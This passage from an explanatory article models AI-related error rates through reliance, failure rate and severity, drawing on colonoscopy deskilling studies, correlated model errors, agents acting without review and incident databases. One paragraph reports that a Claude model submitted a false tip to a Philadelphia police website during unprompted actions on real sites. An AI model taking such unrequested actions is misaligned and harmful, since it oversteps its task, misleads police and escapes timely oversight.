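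Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the whole decline, doctors working without it would miss an adenoma they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients.

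In the product model, this is a rise in h, the reviewer's unaided error rate. Suppose the office reviewer's h goes from 10% to 13% after months of using AI. The product of reliance and failure rate stays at 20 errors per 1,000 reports, but total errors rise from 80 to 98, almost the 100 that the reviewer used to make alone. If a cyberattack takes the AI offline, the total rises to 130.

The study was observational, and the decline has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London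 argues that fatigue or haste alone might have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

The second period also had more male patients, which should have raised the detection rate, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. The adjustment for age used only those two groups, so it could have missed differences within them. The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, which might partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

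Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, were about as common in the second period as in the first (0.063 versus 0.062 per colonoscopy). The missing adenomas may therefore have been mostly less dangerous ones, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the study's own title, offer a more favourable reading. Doctors who expect the AI to spot polyps may put their attention elsewhere, for instance into exposing more of the bowel wall. That does no harm while the AI is working, but hospitals still need people who can manage without it. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as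 a way of generating hypotheses rather than settling the matter. Bauer, who uses its figures, notes that the paper also carries a formal correction.

Later studies found no such decline. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues withdrew the AI after doctors had used it. Experienced doctors then found polyps of at least 5 mm in 27.2% of examinations, compared with 28.3% before they had used AI. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not statistically significant after adjustment for patient type.

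Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the effect might be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. However, the Norwegian result offers limited reassurance, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, close to the Polish one, and the measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm.

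A study from Japan makes the temporary effect less likely. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it over three years at one hospital. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, but their unaided detection rate did not decline.

Doctors can improve a lot in three years, so ordinary learning may have hidden some loss of skill. The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways the matching missed. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. They consider the studies of skill loss too different from one another to support a firm conclusion.

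On this evidence, measuring unaided performance before introducing AI and at intervals afterwards is safer than assuming that AI will raise h by six points or leave it unchanged.

Skill loss would also distort comparisons between trials and practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Adding that to the Polish centres' original 28.4% predicts 36.5% with AI, but the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations. That was 2.9 points higher than in their examinations without AI in the same months and 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced, though the second difference was not significant after adjustment. If using AI had made the doctors worse at unassisted examinations, a trial comparing the two kinds of examination would measure a gain that only made up for part of the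 loss AI had caused.

Bauer's model estimates how much practice people need to keep their skill constant, assuming they learn only from the cases the AI gets wrong. Radiologists whose AI fails 10% of the time would have to handle 92% of cases themselves, and software developers whose AI fails 30% of the time would have to handle 75%. These percentages depend heavily on the assumption, since people can also learn from cases they do without AI.

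### More work at the same error rate

The product is a rate per task, so it doesn't account for the number of tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

An unchanged reversal rate is a good result per change, but it still means more faulty changes when developers submit more. If a developer goes from submitting 100 changes to 200 and the company still reverses 2% of them, reversals rise from two to four. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the 98 extra good changes are worth more than the harm from the two extra bad ones. Someone who has to keep a payment system running may care more about the number of failures a month than about the rate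 per change.

The share of reversed changes also reflects only faults that somebody notices. If overloaded reviewers miss more faults, as in Naito's model, the true error rate could rise without changing that share.

An increase in the number of outputs can do harm even when each output is correct. Hoffmann describes ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire from sound, which Chicago's police began using in 2016. An evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number, and were less likely to make an arrest when they arrived. In the product model, following a correct alert is not an error, so the model leaves out the resulting delay for the next caller.

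### Many users, one model

Suppose 1,000 people each use the same AI for one decision a day, with reliance r = 0.4 and failure rate f = 0.05. On average, they will adopt 20 errors a day. If the AI's failures are independent across users, the total will be close to 20 on nearly every day. But if the AI either works for everyone or fails for everyone, most days will have no errors and about one in 20 will have 400.

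| | Failures scattered among users | Everyone's AI fails together |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 20 | 20 |
| 19 days out of 20 | Usually 11 to 29 | 0 |
| The other day | Usually 11 to 29 | About 400 |

An organisation that can correct 50 mistakes a day would easily handle scattered failures but fall far behind after a simultaneous one. Severity, s, is then no longer a fixed amount per error, because the 400th mistake of the day may go uncorrected for a week. Even if only a tenth of failures affect everyone, a day with about 400 errors will occur once every 200 days on average, while the mean stays near 20 errors a day.

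Real failures often affect everyone with the same kind of case. Hoffmann gives the example of an algorithm that Arkansas used to set the hours of home care for disabled people. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and made wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A shared fault can therefore go undetected, even though in principle it should be easier to find than scattered ones because many people complain about the same thing.

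Giving different users different models would spread the risk only if those models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so choosing the best model from each company may give less variety than it seems to.

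However, AI systems share only some of their errors. In Litvak's test of AI peer review, other systems caught most of the errors that the best one missed. Adding a second model can therefore reduce failures, but the combined failure rate will probably be higher than the product of the two models' rates.

### AI that acts without asking

When an AI carries out an action itself, nobody adopts or rejects its output, so reliance plays no role. The rate of wrong actions is the failure rate, f, minus any that automatic safeguards block. Setting reliance, r, to 1 in the product gives the same number, but the usual ways of lowering r, such as training people to check more carefully, will not help if nobody is in a position to check.

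In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called it unacceptable that the incident took two months to detect and report.

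The tip ended up marked as spam, which kept the harm small, but this safeguard was at the receiving end, after the AI had acted. An analyst could apply the product to the police, with r as the probability that they act on a false tip, though that value would not cover the time they spend on the tip. An AI that deletes a file or makes a payment may cause the damage before anyone receives anything.

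The failure rate also needs a different unit for such systems. An agent (an AI that carries out a task through a series of its own actions) might take 50 actions to finish one job. If 1% of actions are wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 39% of jobs will include at least one wrong action. Someone who reviews only the finished job may approve a correct result without learning how the agent reached it.

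Some systems have a human supervisor who can't realistically intervene. Hoffmann describes accidents in which a car's automated driving system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The drivers were officially in charge but had no time to make a decision, so reliance (r) was effectively 1 for those failures, whatever the drivers thought of the system. Before treating a person as a check on the AI, an analyst should ask how much time that person has to act.

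### What incident reports can show

Many of these cases come from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Hoffmann reported in October 2025 that it held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since the start of that year. The database is a poor basis for estimating reliance, the proportion of wrong AI outputs that people follow, because it seldom records the wrong outputs that people did not follow.

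Hoffmann counts at least 11 incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition. To work out how often police relied on a wrong match, an analyst would also need to know how many wrong matches they rejected. Eleven arrests could mean that police followed 85% of wrong matches, if they rejected two, or about 0.5%, if they rejected 2,000. The count doesn't give the failure rate either, because that would require the total number of searches.

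The database includes near misses, but only those that somebody reported. A reviewer who corrects a bad draft rarely tells a journalist. Hoffmann warns that the collection depends on news coverage and so favours events that attract attention. An average severity calculated from the database would probably be too high for everyday mistakes. The database can still reveal rare, very expensive errors, like the $20,000 payment in the office example.

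The number of reports can rise without AI becoming more dangerous, because more people may be using it or journalists may be paying more attention. Some entries also combine several related events, so the count of harms is approximate.

Other harms never show up as incidents. When doctors find fewer adenomas than they used to, no single patient's examination reveals the change. The Polish researchers detected it only by comparing hundreds of records. Omission errors often go unreported for a similar reason.

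Incident reports are much better at showing how a failure happened. Stein discusses two occasions in the 2003 Iraq war when operators of the American Patriot missile system shot down friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. Two cases are too few to estimate r, but the later analysis traced them to training that put too little emphasis on checking the system's classifications independently. Training is a cause of reliance that an organisation can change, and a drill with false classifications could then measure whether the new training had worked.

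Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory, with detailed information about the AI system involved. That would fill many of the gaps left by news coverage. But estimating reliance would also require organisations using AI to record how often they used the system and the errors their staff caught.
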